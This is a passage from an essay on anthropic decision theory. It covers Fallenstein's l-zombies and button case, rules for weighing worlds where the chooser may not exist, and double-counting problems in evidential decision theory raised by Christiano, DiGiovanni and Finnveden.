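Some of Fallenstein's readers objected to an earlier step, the claim that an l-zombie would wrongly conclude that it exists. A program that nobody runs does not conclude anything, just as a working calculator that nobody ever switches on never gives the sum of 6 and 9. The program in the engineer's drawer has never produced the thought "I exist". If somebody ran it, it would produce that thought, but it would then no longer be an l-zombie and the thought would be true. So a mind can never be wrong in thinking that it exists.

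On this view, the supposed mistake comes from combining two situations. In one, the program runs and produces the thought "I exist". In the other, it does not run and nobody exists. Fallenstein judges the thought from the first situation by the facts of the second. This is like saying that a woman who stayed in Leeds was wrong about where she was because she would have said "I am in Paris" if she had gone there.

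If this is right, the impartial woman never had reason to worry. She was afraid of being one of a trillion minds that would all reason as she does, but the l-zombies among them are not reasoning. Her experience therefore shows that she is not an l-zombie, rather than merely justifying a rule that happens to do no harm.

The main reply compares the program to pi. The googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) has a definite value before anyone computes it. Likewise, a program that always gives the same answer to the same question has a definite output, whether or not anybody runs it.

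The objectors answered that running a program changes whether it has ever produced anything, whereas computing a digit of pi does not change the digit. The dispute is partly about the word "output". In one sense, an output is an event, such as the appearance of "15" on a screen, and an unrun program has none. In the other sense, the output is what *would* appear if somebody ran the program, and this can be a settled mathematical fact even if nobody ever does. Statisticians have long used facts of the second sort, such as how much wheat a plot of land would have produced with a fertiliser that nobody put on it.

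Once we distinguish the two senses, the objection defeats only part of Fallenstein's argument. A mind that is never run has no beliefs, so it can't falsely believe that it exists. But the predictor doesn't need it to have beliefs. On tails, she destroys or saves humanity based on what the chooser's procedure would output, which is a decision in the second sense. A farmer deciding whether to buy fertiliser is in the same position, since he bases his choice on a harvest that may never exist.

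It is unclear whether she could discover this without running the procedure. One reader imagined a man who denies having installed anything that runs other people's code, because his program only reads the code, works out what it would display if it ran, and displays that. But running code normally amounts to the same thing. Likewise, a predictor who worked through the chooser's thoughts step by step might have produced those thoughts. The chooser would then exist as a simulation and would not be an l-zombie.

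People can sometimes learn a program's output without running it. Someone who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can guess that it would turn 10,000 into 20,000. Someone who has read a program's code can sometimes prove that it will never stop, which running it could not show. Similarly, a predictor could read a woman's old letters and infer how she would answer.

For a functional decision theorist, though, the prediction method matters, as it did with Prometheus, and a forecast based on old letters may hardly depend on the chooser's procedure. The more closely the predictor follows the procedure's steps, the more clearly her forecast depends on it, but the more she seems to be running it. Fallenstein's argument requires a method that makes the forecast depend on the procedure without running it, just as a mathematician can know that the sum of any two odd numbers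 is even without adding them. Such methods exist for simple programs, but nobody knows how far they would work for a human mind agonising over whether to destroy humanity.

### Choosing as if one might not exist

If such a predictor is possible, the chooser might try to justify the updateless answer by saying that she could be the unrun mind on tails. Let *q* be her credence that she is. Saying "destroy humanity" leads to survival with probability *q*, and saying "save humanity" leads to survival with probability 1 − *q*, so "destroy humanity" is better only if *q* is above 0.5, meaning she thinks it more likely than not that she does not exist. In the pi case, paying loses $1,000 if she exists and gains $1,000,000 if she does not, so any *q* above 1/1001 would justify paying, as long as she cares about the money either way.

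But the objection about outputs implies that *q* should be zero in both cases. If an unrun mind has no thoughts, then a person who is having thoughts cannot give any credence to being one. The updateless answer has to come from weighting policies by the 0.999 probability that tails had before the toss. She can use that weight while being certain that she exists and that the coin landed heads. She then chooses as if she might not exist, without believing it. In *SUDT*, Fallenstein also uses l-zombies to defend updateless choices, but says that the argument still works if there are none.

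Her own existence may matter less to the argument than it first appears. If she cares only about worlds where she exists, the blue-sky case gives her no reason to help anyone on tails. If she cares about humanity whether or not she exists, it makes no difference to her whether she would have been alive on tails. Either way, she still has to decide whether a disaster she knows did not happen should count in her choice now. Defenders of Guaranteed Payoffs say it should not, and proving that she exists will not settle whether they are right.

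Fallenstein separates the choice from the belief, and recommends telling the predictor to destroy humanity while being deeply sad about it. Someone giving this answer might feel cheerful, because people who would give it usually save humanity. But when the coin lands tails and humanity survives, nobody runs that thought, so nobody feels cheerful. Only someone whose world is about to end actually gives the answer.

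This is also where Fallenstein and Dai disagree about the button. Dai meant his case to bear on the Great Filter, a hypothetical obstacle that stops almost all life from spreading through space. Humanity's prospects are good if it has already passed the filter, and most people would call it bad news if the filter is still ahead. Dai argued that since it is better to choose a late disaster than an early one, learning that the filter is late cannot be bad news. Fallenstein would press the button but would not be glad to learn that the disaster was still to come. A commenter on Dai's post similarly argued that people who already know they exist gain nothing from having been allowed to get this far. Dai replied that he did not really know why we call any news good or bad, and that he might have been wrong.

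## How to weigh outcomes when the choice settles whether one exists

In the counterfactual mugging, many sensible people agree with a chooser who updates on what she sees. Another of Fallenstein's 2014 cases is a stronger objection to updating, because in it a woman who updates pays for something that her payment cannot affect.

### The button

A predictor puts a woman and her friends into suspended animation and wakes them in 2100. While they slept, humanity either flourished or died out. The predictor hands the woman a button and explains that either humanity flourished and the predictor expected her to press it, or humanity died out and the predictor expected her not to. In any other case she would have woken at the same time, but without a button. Pressing harms her and has no other effect. The harm in Fallenstein's original version was gruesome, but Fallenstein later agreed that a trivial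 one would make the point just as well. Suppose pressing lowers the outcome's value by 1, on a scale where humanity's survival is worth 1,000 and its extinction 0.

The woman might reason that, because the predictor is hardly ever wrong, humanity almost certainly flourished if she presses and almost certainly died out if she does not. A loss of 1 seems small by comparison, so she presses.

But pressing does nothing for humanity. It looks like good news only because of how the predictor chooses who gets a button. Suppose there are 2,000 worlds with one such woman in each. Half the women would press and half would not, humanity flourished in half of each group's worlds, and the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. Of the 1,000 women who would press, 500 have a button, and 495 of those live in a flourishing world. Of the 1,000 who would not press, 500 also have a button, but only 5 of those live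 in a flourishing world. If we also count the women without a button, though, 500 women in each group live in a flourishing world.

One of Fallenstein's readers thought that anyone who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem should press the button too. Another commenter replied that the two cases differ in what a person would want to commit to beforehand. A commitment to one-box leads the predictor to fill the box, while a commitment to press doesn't change humanity's chances and loses 1 whenever the button appears. The button case is therefore more like the smoking lesion problem, where not smoking is good news but doesn't remove the lesion.

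### Three ways to add up the outcomes

Humanity either flourished or died out, and the predictor was either right or wrong, which gives four possible worlds. Fallenstein notes that their exact probabilities matter little. With even odds on humanity's survival, the probabilities are as follows.

| World | Prior probability | If she would press | If she would not press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourished, predictor right | 0.495 | Button, worth 999 | No button, worth 1,000 |
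| Flourished, predictor wrong | 0.005 | No button, worth 1,000 | Button, worth 1,000 |
| Died out, predictor right | 0.495 | No button, worth 0 | Button, worth 0 |
| Died out, predictor wrong | 0.005 | Button, worth −1 | No button, worth 0 |

Let P(*w*) be the prior probability of a world *w*, and U(*w*, *a*) its value if her policy is *a*. Let *m*(*w*, *a*) be 1 if the version of her who holds a button and makes this choice exists in that world under that policy, and 0 if not. The woman herself is alive in all four worlds. Where *m* is 0, the missing version of her is an l-zombie, in Fallenstein's terms. Σ means "add up over all the worlds".

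The *conditional rule* tells her to update on the fact that she exists with the button, and then maximise:

V(*a*) = Σ P(*w*) *m*(*w*, *a*) U(*w*, *a*) / Σ P(*w*) *m*(*w*, *a*).

The *zero rule* tells her to keep the prior probabilities, but to count every world without her as worth 0:

V(*a*) = Σ P(*w*) *m*(*w*, *a*) U(*w*, *a*).

The *all-worlds rule* tells her to keep the prior probabilities and count every world at its full value:

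V(*a*) = Σ P(*w*) U(*w*, *a*).

This last rule is the one that Fallenstein defends in *SUDT*. For pressing, the three calculations are:

- Conditional rule: (0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1) / 0.5 = 989
- Zero rule: 0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1 = 494.5
- All-worlds rule: 494.5 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 499.5

| Rule | Pressing | Not pressing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 989 | 10 | Press |
| Zero | 494.5 | 5 | Press |
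| All-worlds | 499.5 | 500 | Do not press |

Only the all-worlds rule gives the right answer. Its two figures differ by 0.5, which is the loss from pressing multiplied by the one-in-two chance of being given a button.

An evidential decision theorist who updates on having the button follows the conditional rule, so she presses it. A causal decision theorist can make the same update, but he does not press, because pressing would not cause humanity to have survived. The case therefore does not show that updating on one's existence is itself a mistake, since the mistake may lie in combining that update with evidential decision theory.

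Fallenstein considers revising the conditional rule so that the woman rules out a world only if she would not have the button there under *any* policy. In each of the four worlds, she would have the button under one of the two policies, so she would rule out nothing and would not press. Fallenstein finds this revision ad hoc because it makes the result depend on which actions are listed as options. Adding an action that the woman would never take could bring a world back into the calculation.

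### What never existing is worth

The conditional rule and the zero rule often agree. Let N(*a*) be the prior probability that the agent exists to make the choice if her policy is *a*. N(*a*) is the denominator in the conditional rule, so the zero rule's value for any policy is N(*a*) times the conditional rule's value. If N(*a*) is the same for every policy, both rules rank the policies in the same order. In ordinary life, a person's choice has no bearing on whether she exists to make it, so it makes no difference whether she rules out the worlds without her or gives them zero value.

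In the button case, pressing changes *which* worlds the woman exists in, but N is 0.5 either way, so the two rules must still agree. They can disagree about Prometheus, the god who creates people he expects to take one box. Suppose again that he is right 99% of the time, and that the chooser's life is worth $500 to her apart from the money in the boxes. Under the conditional rule, one-boxing is worth $600 and two-boxing is worth $700. Under the zero rule, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $600 = $594 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $700 = $7.

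The zero rule is flawed because it makes choices depend on the zero point of the utility scale, which is normally as arbitrary as the zero point of the Celsius scale. Adding the same amount to the value of every outcome should not change what anyone chooses, and under the conditional rule and the all-worlds rule it doesn't. Under the zero rule, however, adding a constant *c* raises the value of a policy by *c* × N(*a*), which is more for policies that make her more likely to exist. If we subtract 1,000 from the value of every outcome in the Prometheus problem, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × (−400) = −396 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × (−300) = −3. She then switches to taking both boxes, although her situation and preferences are the same.

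The reversal happens because the zero rule still counts never existing as 0 after everything else has moved. If we let *k* be the value of never existing, and move it along with the rest, one-boxing is ahead by

0.98 × (*v* − *k*) + 97,

where *v* is the value of her life apart from the money. Only the difference between *v* and *k* matters now, so the scale's zero point has dropped out. But she has to say how much better it is to live her life than never to have lived, and updating never asks her for that number. Fallenstein makes this an objection to treating the zero rule as a version of updating. A person who updates has no need to decide what never existing is worth, so it would be strange if the number appeared as soon as somebody wrote her reasoning in a different form.

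The question also arises for the all-worlds rule. Suppose the predictor *creates* the woman only in the cases where the predictor would have given her a button. If humanity has an even chance of flourishing, this changes nothing, since she has a one-in-two chance of existing whatever her policy. But if humanity has a 90% chance of flourishing, her prior chance of existing is 0.892 if she would press and 0.108 if she would not. The all-worlds rule now recommends pressing if her life is worth more than about 1.14 to her, compared with never existing. Her reason for pressing would be to secure her own existence, as in the Prometheus problem, rather than humanity's survival.

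Someone could also defend the zero rule by saying that perhaps the woman doesn't care about worlds where she is not there to choose. Fallenstein accepts that a person with these preferences should press the button, but doubts that anyone has them. In the worlds without a button, the woman still wakes up in 2100 among her friends. She would have to be indifferent to a version of herself who was exactly like her until five seconds ago, when the predictor didn't give her a button.

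### Caring less about worlds without oneself

Dai suggested a compromise, in which a person cares less about worlds where she does not exist to make the choice, without being indifferent to them. Let λ be the weight she gives those worlds, so that λ = 0 gives the zero rule and λ = 1 the all-worlds rule. He tests it on a counterfactual mugging with very close stakes. A fair coin has landed so that the predictor asks for $100. Had it landed the other way, the predictor would have paid $101 to someone who would have handed over the $100. By the prior, a policy of paying is worth

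λ × 0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100,

which is positive only if λ is above 100/101, or about 0.99. A fully updateless chooser pays, and anyone with a slightly weaker concern for the other world refuses.

With other stakes, even slight concern is enough for the chooser to accept the loss. If the predictor would have paid $10,000, she pays whenever λ is above 0.01. In Fallenstein's version, where the coin had a 999 in 1,000 chance of landing tails, she should tell the predictor to destroy humanity whenever λ is above 1/999. So the compromise won't satisfy many of the people who find that answer monstrous.

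Weighting the other worlds by λ works less well in the button case. Pressing is worth 494.5 + 5λ and not pressing is worth 5 + 495λ, so she presses unless λ is above about 0.999. Even if she gives the other worlds 99% of their full weight, she still presses, which loses 1 and gains nothing. Because she cares slightly more about worlds in which she has a button, she prefers to have it in a flourishing one.

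Dai also mentions a version that discounts only part of what she cares about. Her values about other people would stay updateless, while her values about herself would change with what she observes. This version handles the button correctly. Humanity's survival counts in full in every world, so pressing the button adds nothing to it, and she keeps her 1. The version works only if none of the 1,000 comes from her own enjoyment of living in a flourishing world. Otherwise, she could again use the button to place herself there.

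A reader of *SUDT* had raised a related objection. Fallenstein's mugging has only good and bad outcomes for humanity, but a chooser might also distinguish a good future she gets to enjoy from one in a world she doesn't inhabit. If she doesn't care what happens in other worlds, she should ask the predictor to save humanity after the coin lands heads. Fallenstein replied that decision theory isn't meant to tell people what to value, and that someone with those values should indeed give that answer. But Fallenstein had tried imagining being an l-zombie whose answer would affect the real world, and still cared what happened there. The reader conceded that most people care somewhat about other worlds, and suggested excluding selfish preferences from the calculation altogether, as a judge sets aside her own interests.

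It is hard to say where such preferences come from in the first place. Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, borrows three designs for a selfish agent from work on AI:

- It values only its own perceptions.
- It has a fixed set of values that includes a detailed description of itself.
- It starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation stops caring about anybody who has not made the same observation.

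Humans are not born with a detailed description of themselves in their brains, so Dai thinks that only the other two designs could explain where human selfishness comes from. Agents of either design refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, and both would want to change themselves if they could foresee the problem. In the comments, he gives a simpler example in which a selfish woman is about to become two people, one of whom will choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two for the other. Before the split, she wants that person to choose the two units, because she has no reason to favour either successor. After the split, the one choosing takes the single unit for herself.

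Vladimir Nesov's approach of identifying with an algorithm would avoid this, but most people do not feel as though they are algorithms. Dai considers two other responses. The woman could freeze her values as they are now, so that future observations do not narrow them further. Or she could decide that the narrowing was an error and undo it, but if she goes back to before her first observation, she is no longer selfish at all. Dai doesn't know which is right. One commenter doubted that selfishness needs a description, since a person can point to herself, just as the word "here" picks out a place without describing it. That may explain how a newborn baby can care about itself, but not why one of two copies should stop caring about the other as soon as they see different things.

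### Counting the same evidence twice

The button case requires a strange predictor, but updating can also lead an evidential decision theorist astray when she uses a calculator, as in an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. She has no idea whether a mathematical claim is true, so she gives it a credence of 0.5. A calculator that is right 99% of the time displays "true". Someone then offers her a bet that wins $1 if the claim is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

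The bet looks terrible. Her credence should now be 0.99, so on average she would lose about $9. But suppose that the universe is so large that it contains a great many copies of her, *n* in all, each with her own calculator and the same offer if it displays "true". Suppose also that she cares about their total winnings, and knows that every copy who sees "true" will choose as she does. An evidential decision theorist then reasons as follows:

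1. The calculator displays "true", so the claim has a probability of 0.99.
2. If the claim is true, 0.99*n* copies have seen "true" and will bet with her, winning $0.99*n* in total.
3. If it is false, only 0.01*n* copies have seen "true", and they will lose $10*n* in total.
4. Betting is therefore worth 0.99 × $0.99*n* − 0.01 × $10*n* = $0.88*n*.

She takes the bet, and would take it for any possible loss below $9,801. But by the credences she had before looking at the calculator, a policy of betting on "true" is worth 0.5 × $0.99*n* − 0.5 × $10*n*, or about −$4.5*n*, and she should risk no more than $99 to win $1.

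Christiano thinks she has used the calculator's display twice, first in step 1 to raise her credence and again in steps 2 and 3 to work out how many copies are betting with her. Counting copies is part of EDT, because her choice is evidence about what all of them do, so he drops step 1. In his view, an evidential decision theorist should calculate with her prior credences, and updating only describes how the sums come out in ordinary cases.

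*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) gives another example, from the philosopher R. A. Briggs, in which double counting guarantees a loss. It uses the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, scientists toss a fair coin and put a woman called Beauty to sleep. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. With the small amounts in the example set at $1, she gets these offers:

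| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on Sunday | Wins $17 | Loses $14 |
| At each awakening | Loses $19 | Wins $6, twice |
| Total if she accepts every offer | Loses $2 | Loses $2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 to her on average. When she wakes, the self-indication assumption gives her a credence of 2/3 in tails, because tails produces more awakenings. As an evidential decision theorist, she also counts the winnings on tails twice, because if she accepts today, she accepts on the other day too. The waking bet seems worth 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67. She accepts every bet and loses $2 however the coin landed. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*.

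Beauty could avoid the loss by giving up either half of her reasoning. If she kept her credence in tails at 1/2, the waking bet would be worth −$3.50. If she kept the credence of 2/3 but followed CDT, she would count only the $6 she could win today, and the bet would be worth about −$2.33. So she cannot tell from the loss alone which half to give up.

### The defence of updating

DiGiovanni argues that the right choice depends on whether one can commit in advance. He points out that if Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the Sunday bet, so nobody can exploit her. If she cannot commit, she wakes thinking tails twice as likely as heads, and the waking bet is a good one by those credences. In his view, she shouldn't refuse it just because it would have been a bad plan on Sunday, since she is no longer choosing on Sunday. He treats the counterfactual mugging the same way.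 Someone who can commit in advance should commit to paying, but someone who faces the predictor without having committed should refuse.

This is consistent, but it means that on Sunday, Beauty would pay up to $3.50 to stop herself from accepting the waking bet, although she expects to have good reason to accept it when she wakes. DiGiovanni can reply that people who make commitments are often in this position. His critics think it is a sign of faulty reasoning, because Beauty's aims haven't changed and, on most views, she has learned nothing on waking that she did not expect to learn.

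A stronger part of the defence concerns what beliefs are for. How likely the coin is to have landed tails seems to be a question about the coin. On Christiano's view, however, an evidential decision theorist shouldn't update before she calculates, but a causal decision theorist may. If a woman is unsure which theory is right, her credence in tails would have to depend on how far she trusts EDT. It would also depend on how much she cares about her copies, because a selfish woman with a calculator has no reason to add up their winnings. DiGiovanni knows of no other subject on which beliefs should depend on a person's values in this way. Christiano could answer that she can believe what she likes about the coin as long as she chooses by the prior. *SUDT* treats the matter this way, which makes the complaint much weaker.

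DiGiovanni also argues that updating less does not reliably prevent these losses. Under a very cautious rule, a person rules out only worlds that contain nobody with her evidence and keeps the relative odds of the rest unchanged. With enough copies in the universe, some calculators will display "true" whether or not the claim is true, so a woman who follows this rule rules out nothing and refuses Christiano's bet. But she still takes a loss in a case Conitzer published in 2017. Two women share a bank account. One wakes only if there is a white room, and the other only if there is a black room. The probability is 1/4 that there is only a white room, 1/4 that there is only a black room, and 1/2 that there are both.

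A woman who wakes in the white room can rule out the possibility that there is only a black one, since she would not have woken in that case. Her credence that there are two rooms therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If she also assumes that the other woman reasons and bets as she does, a bet on two rooms counts twice if she wins and once if she loses. She will then risk up to $4 to win $1, whereas the best policy chosen in advance is to risk at most $2. For an evidential decision theorist, this seems to be the clearest warning against updating on one's existence, because even the mildest form, ruling out worlds in which one would not have woken, leads to double counting.

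DiGiovanni's other example shows the opposite fault. Ten people sit in separate cubicles. If a fair coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone with a red jacket can take a bet that wins $6 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of accepting costs each person 20 cents on average. But a selfish woman who follows the cautious rule and finds she has a red jacket still gives heads a credence of 1/2, so she values the bet at $2.50 and accepts. If she had updated to a credence of 10/11 in tails, she would have refused.

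Here the cautious rule gives tails too little weight. It would match the best policy chosen in advance if the chooser cared about the others' losses as much as her own and expected them to choose exactly as she does. DiGiovanni acknowledges that it is plausible but not established that people in the same position could reason alike and still decide differently. Neither example is a problem for a chooser who picks a policy by the prior and never updates, because she refuses the red-jacket bet and risks no more than $2 on the two rooms.

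One commenter argued that Beauty can account for her second awakening in her credence or in her stakes, but should not do both. The commenter compared DiGiovanni to someone who follows two recipes for purple paint, one that adds the red before the blue and one that adds it after, and so adds the red twice. DiGiovanni replied that the two recipes have the same purpose, while a rule for forming beliefs and a rule for making choices have different purposes. He seems right about that, but it doesn't show that the two rules can be combined safely.

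### The dispute in 2026

Finnveden sided with Christiano in *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* (2026). He regards the bad bets as "dumb and surely-avoidable accounting errors" that can happen in everyday situations. They trouble him more than the counterfactual mugging, where updating only makes the chooser miss a gain, because an evidential decision theorist seems to do worse than a causal one when offered these bets.

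He also now thinks that mathematical proofs cause the same trouble as observations. Suppose there are two unproved claims, each with a probability of 1/2. Half of a woman's copies try to prove one and half try to prove the other, and each succeeds if her claim is true. The woman proves hers, so her credence that both are true rises from 1/4 to 1/2. But if both are true, twice as many copies have found a proof and are making the same bet. She will therefore risk up to $2 to win $1 on both being true, while the best policy chosen in advance would risk at most $1.

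Christiano's remedy is to choose by one's prior and never change it, but no human has a complete and consistent prior. Finnveden has a better idea of what he believes now than of what his prior is. He can produce a credence in a new claim after a minute's thought, but a full set of credences produced this way would contradict one another. To make them consistent he would have to reason and learn, and he does not know how to do that without the kind of updating he is trying to avoid.

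One person who replied to Finnveden was not worried, because humans can follow rough rules for now, such as keeping their options open and treating others well, and work out the exact prior later with better help. The same person also questioned whether EDT recommends the bad bets at all. A woman's bets on two theorems are also evidence about how countless distant people bet on other questions. She knows so little about their situations that she can only judge their bets as if in advance, and by that standard she wants them not to double count. Since her choice is evidence about theirs, she should not double count either. Finnveden thought this might be correct but found it unsatisfying, because it works only if most bets are small and the universe is large. If a decision were important and widespread enough, EDT might still recommend double counting.

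Another reply blamed EDT instead of updating, and concerned a case of Finnveden's about a woman with $10 to give to charity. She could donate it now, or buy a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 for the charity. She can also cheaply make copies of herself, and plans to make 1,000 of them, all with her present evidence, if the ticket wins. There would then be 1,001 people in her position if she wins and one if she loses. Under the self-indication assumption, her probability of winning, given that she follows this plan, is

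(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91.

An evidential decision theorist therefore values the plan at $91 for the charity and buys the ticket, which is really worth $1 on average. The person replying agreed that this is foolish, but blamed it on choosing an act because of what it is evidence for. They thought a theory like FDT, which is based on what would happen if she chose differently, should not recommend the plan even if she updates. Someone else answered that they knew of no case where EDT goes wrong in this way without updating on one's existence, so the fault must lie in combining the two.

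In both the button and lottery ticket cases, the woman's choice changes where people with her evidence are, and she mistakes this for a change in how well things are going. The causal decision theorist updates and still keeps his 1, which is some reason to blame EDT. But he also takes both of Prometheus's boxes and refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging, so switching to his theory would not satisfy anyone who thinks those choices are mistakes.
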